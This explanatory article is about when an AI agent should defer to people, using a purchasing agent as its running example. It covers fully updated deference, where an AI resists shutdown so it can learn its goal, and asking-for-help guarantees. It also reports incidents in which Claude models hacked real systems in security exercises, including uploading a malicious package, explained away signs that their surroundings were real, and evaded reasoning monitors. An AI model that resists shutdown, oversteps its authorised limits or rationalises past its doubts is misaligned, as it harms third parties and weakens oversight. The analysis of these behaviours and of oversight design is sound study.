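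Designers can't fix this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Confident mistakes are difficult to catch because the agent calculates Δ from its own beliefs. Suppose it is 99% sure about a kind of order that is right only 80% of the time. Ordering at once is actually worth 4 on average, while deferring to the fallible manager is worth 7.4. Deferring would gain 3.4, but the agent calculates that it would lose 0.3, so it sees no reason to defer in the cases the manager should check.

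### When the agent expects to learn nothing more

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise a deeper objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. If the robot can get that knowledge another way, it no longer has a reason to defer.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. While it can't tell which, letting people switch it off may be better than guessing, but it does better still by resisting, finding out which of the three is right and producing that. If people want none of the three, it will pursue the wrong goal with no doubts left. An AI that foresees losing its doubts has a reason to resist from the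 start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might gain by disabling its switch, learning what it needs and deciding for itself.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten that an agent becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave the right one a probability of zero. Suppose the purchasing agent starts out giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the manager cares about delivery times. By Bayes' rule, three complaints, each 100 times as likely if the manager does care, raise that probability to 99.9%. If it had started at zero, no number of complaints would raise it.

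Russell also pointed out that continuing to observe is an action. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the agent can't be sure people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask. If the agent settles on a goal that is only slightly wrong, people may still get 99.9% of what they wanted, which is probably more than they would achieve on their own.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent will stop deferring once it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. He also believes that any learning rule people can currently write down would settle on something far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten identifies the central question as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing can correct, but doesn't take a side.

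A milder version of the problem can affect an agent that never resists anything. Russell's argument depends on the agent continuing to receive evidence. If the purchasing agent has stopped asking about suppliers, and the manager reviews only the purchases the agent asks about, the three complaints may never come, and the agent can stay wrong even though it would readily change its mind. Random checks are one way to supply the missing evidence.

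### Guarantees from asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can ask for help less and less often and still avoid a disaster it can't undo. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities across all steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

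If the share of steps at which the agent asks for help falls to zero as tasks get longer, its worst-case chance of catastrophe generally approaches 100%, whatever method it uses. This is true even if the mentor would certainly have avoided the catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 100 million steps, a million sections and 10,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 99% of the sections, where it can only guess and is wrong about half the time. Even if each wrong guess carries at most a one-in-two-million risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only about four in a million.

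The rate of questions can fall towards zero safely under stronger assumptions. The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. For some families, the situations must also arise with a certain amount of randomness. In addition, what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. If μ(*x*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) is what the mentor would do there, then some constant *L* must satisfy

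|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

for every pair of situations.

With this method, the agent asks the mentor when the situation is too different from any in which the mentor has already shown the action the agent is about to take. It also asks at random, with the same probability at every step, even when everything looks familiar, and uses those answers to correct its policy. So this method, which has a proof of safety, doesn't rely on the agent's doubts alone.

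The rate of random questions falls very slowly as the task gets longer. For a task of T steps, in which *n* numbers describe each situation, the probability of a random question is T<sup>−1/(4*n*+2)</sup>. With a million steps, this is 10% if *n* is 1 and 72% if *n* is 10. Reaching 10% with ten numbers would take 10<sup>42</sup> steps. Plaut and colleagues chose these settings to make the proof work, so a practical system might need fewer questions, but it would not have the same guarantee.

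The mentor in this model is always available, never gets tired and follows a fixed policy. The policy doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application.

The assumption that similar situations call for similar actions can also fail. Two purchases may look identical in the agent's records, so that the distance between them is zero, but need different suppliers because their deadlines differ.

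### Doubts that led to no question

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model used login details leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's live database.

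The model had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident separately to other copies of the same model, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion at only 1% of its actions. It once wrote that a page "smells like the REAL internet", then concluded at the next step that it was probably looking at a simulation.

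The model did have some doubt. Anthropic replayed the incident up to various points and questioned the model, which at one point put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Under the cost rule, a 5% chance is enough reason to ask when a mistake is more than twenty times as bad as a question, and breaking into a stranger's system surely is. When asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%. In cases where it acknowledged possible harm, it took this back 56% of the time when challenged, and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

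Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that figure was near zero. A trigger based on the model's stated doubts would therefore have been most likely to fire early, before it had put much work into the plan.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different confident mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company was reachable and shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

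No person was involved while the models worked, so the models could have stopped but had nobody to ask. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. The incidents are good evidence that a model can explain away signs it would otherwise recognise, but they are not good evidence of how often this happens.

Only some kinds of monitoring by another model helped. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them, like the model, to treat everything as simulated. The filters against cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

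A random 3% sample would have had only a 19% chance of including any of the seven runs involved in these incidents. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts for signs of internet access. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that this search missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. When mistakes are very rare and very harmful, searching for specific warning signs is more useful than checking a small random sample.

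### Combining requests, gates and random checks

A company can use requests for what the agent doubts, action gates for steps it can't undo, and random or scheduled checks for everything else. The random checks also help to decide where a gate is worthwhile. A gate pays for itself if

error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of a check.

Suppose 200 of the 9,000 purchases the agent made without asking are large, irreversible orders, for which a mistake costs 5,000. A mistake in each of the other 8,800 costs 100. Sampling has put the error rate at about 1% for both groups, reviewers catch half the mistakes, and a check costs 5. A check then saves an average of 25 on a large order and 0.50 on a small one. The manager should therefore review every large order before the agent places it, and leave the small ones to random checks. Checking all 200 large orders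 costs 1,000 and prevents one mistake on average, which saves 5,000.

Official guidance mixes triggers similarly. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, tells organisations to define when a person must approve an action. It lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Organisations have to detect unusual behaviour while the agent works, but they can set approval rules for the other three in advance.

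People who favour asking on demand object that every added check takes attention away from the agent's requests. Krentsel and colleagues also treat human judgment as a scarce resource that should be divided carefully among the decisions that need it. In the purchasing example, the 270 random checks cost 1,350, while the 2.7 mistakes they find would have cost only 270. The checks also give the manager 27% more to review, on top of the 1,000 requests. Suppose 300 of those requests concern purchases that would otherwise go wrong. If the extra work makes the manager miss another 1% of these, three more mistakes get through, which is more than the random checks find. Approval fatigue makes this plausible.

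The objection is strong if the same person has to do the random checks between requests. But no agent is waiting for the result of a random check, so a colleague can do it when they have time. What the checks reveal can also save more money than they cost. In the example, raising the threshold to 97% saved a net 2,500 per 10,000 purchases, more than the 1,350 spent on checking. If repeated samples reveal nothing that would change the threshold or the gates, the company can check fewer purchases until it changes the model, the suppliers or the instructions.
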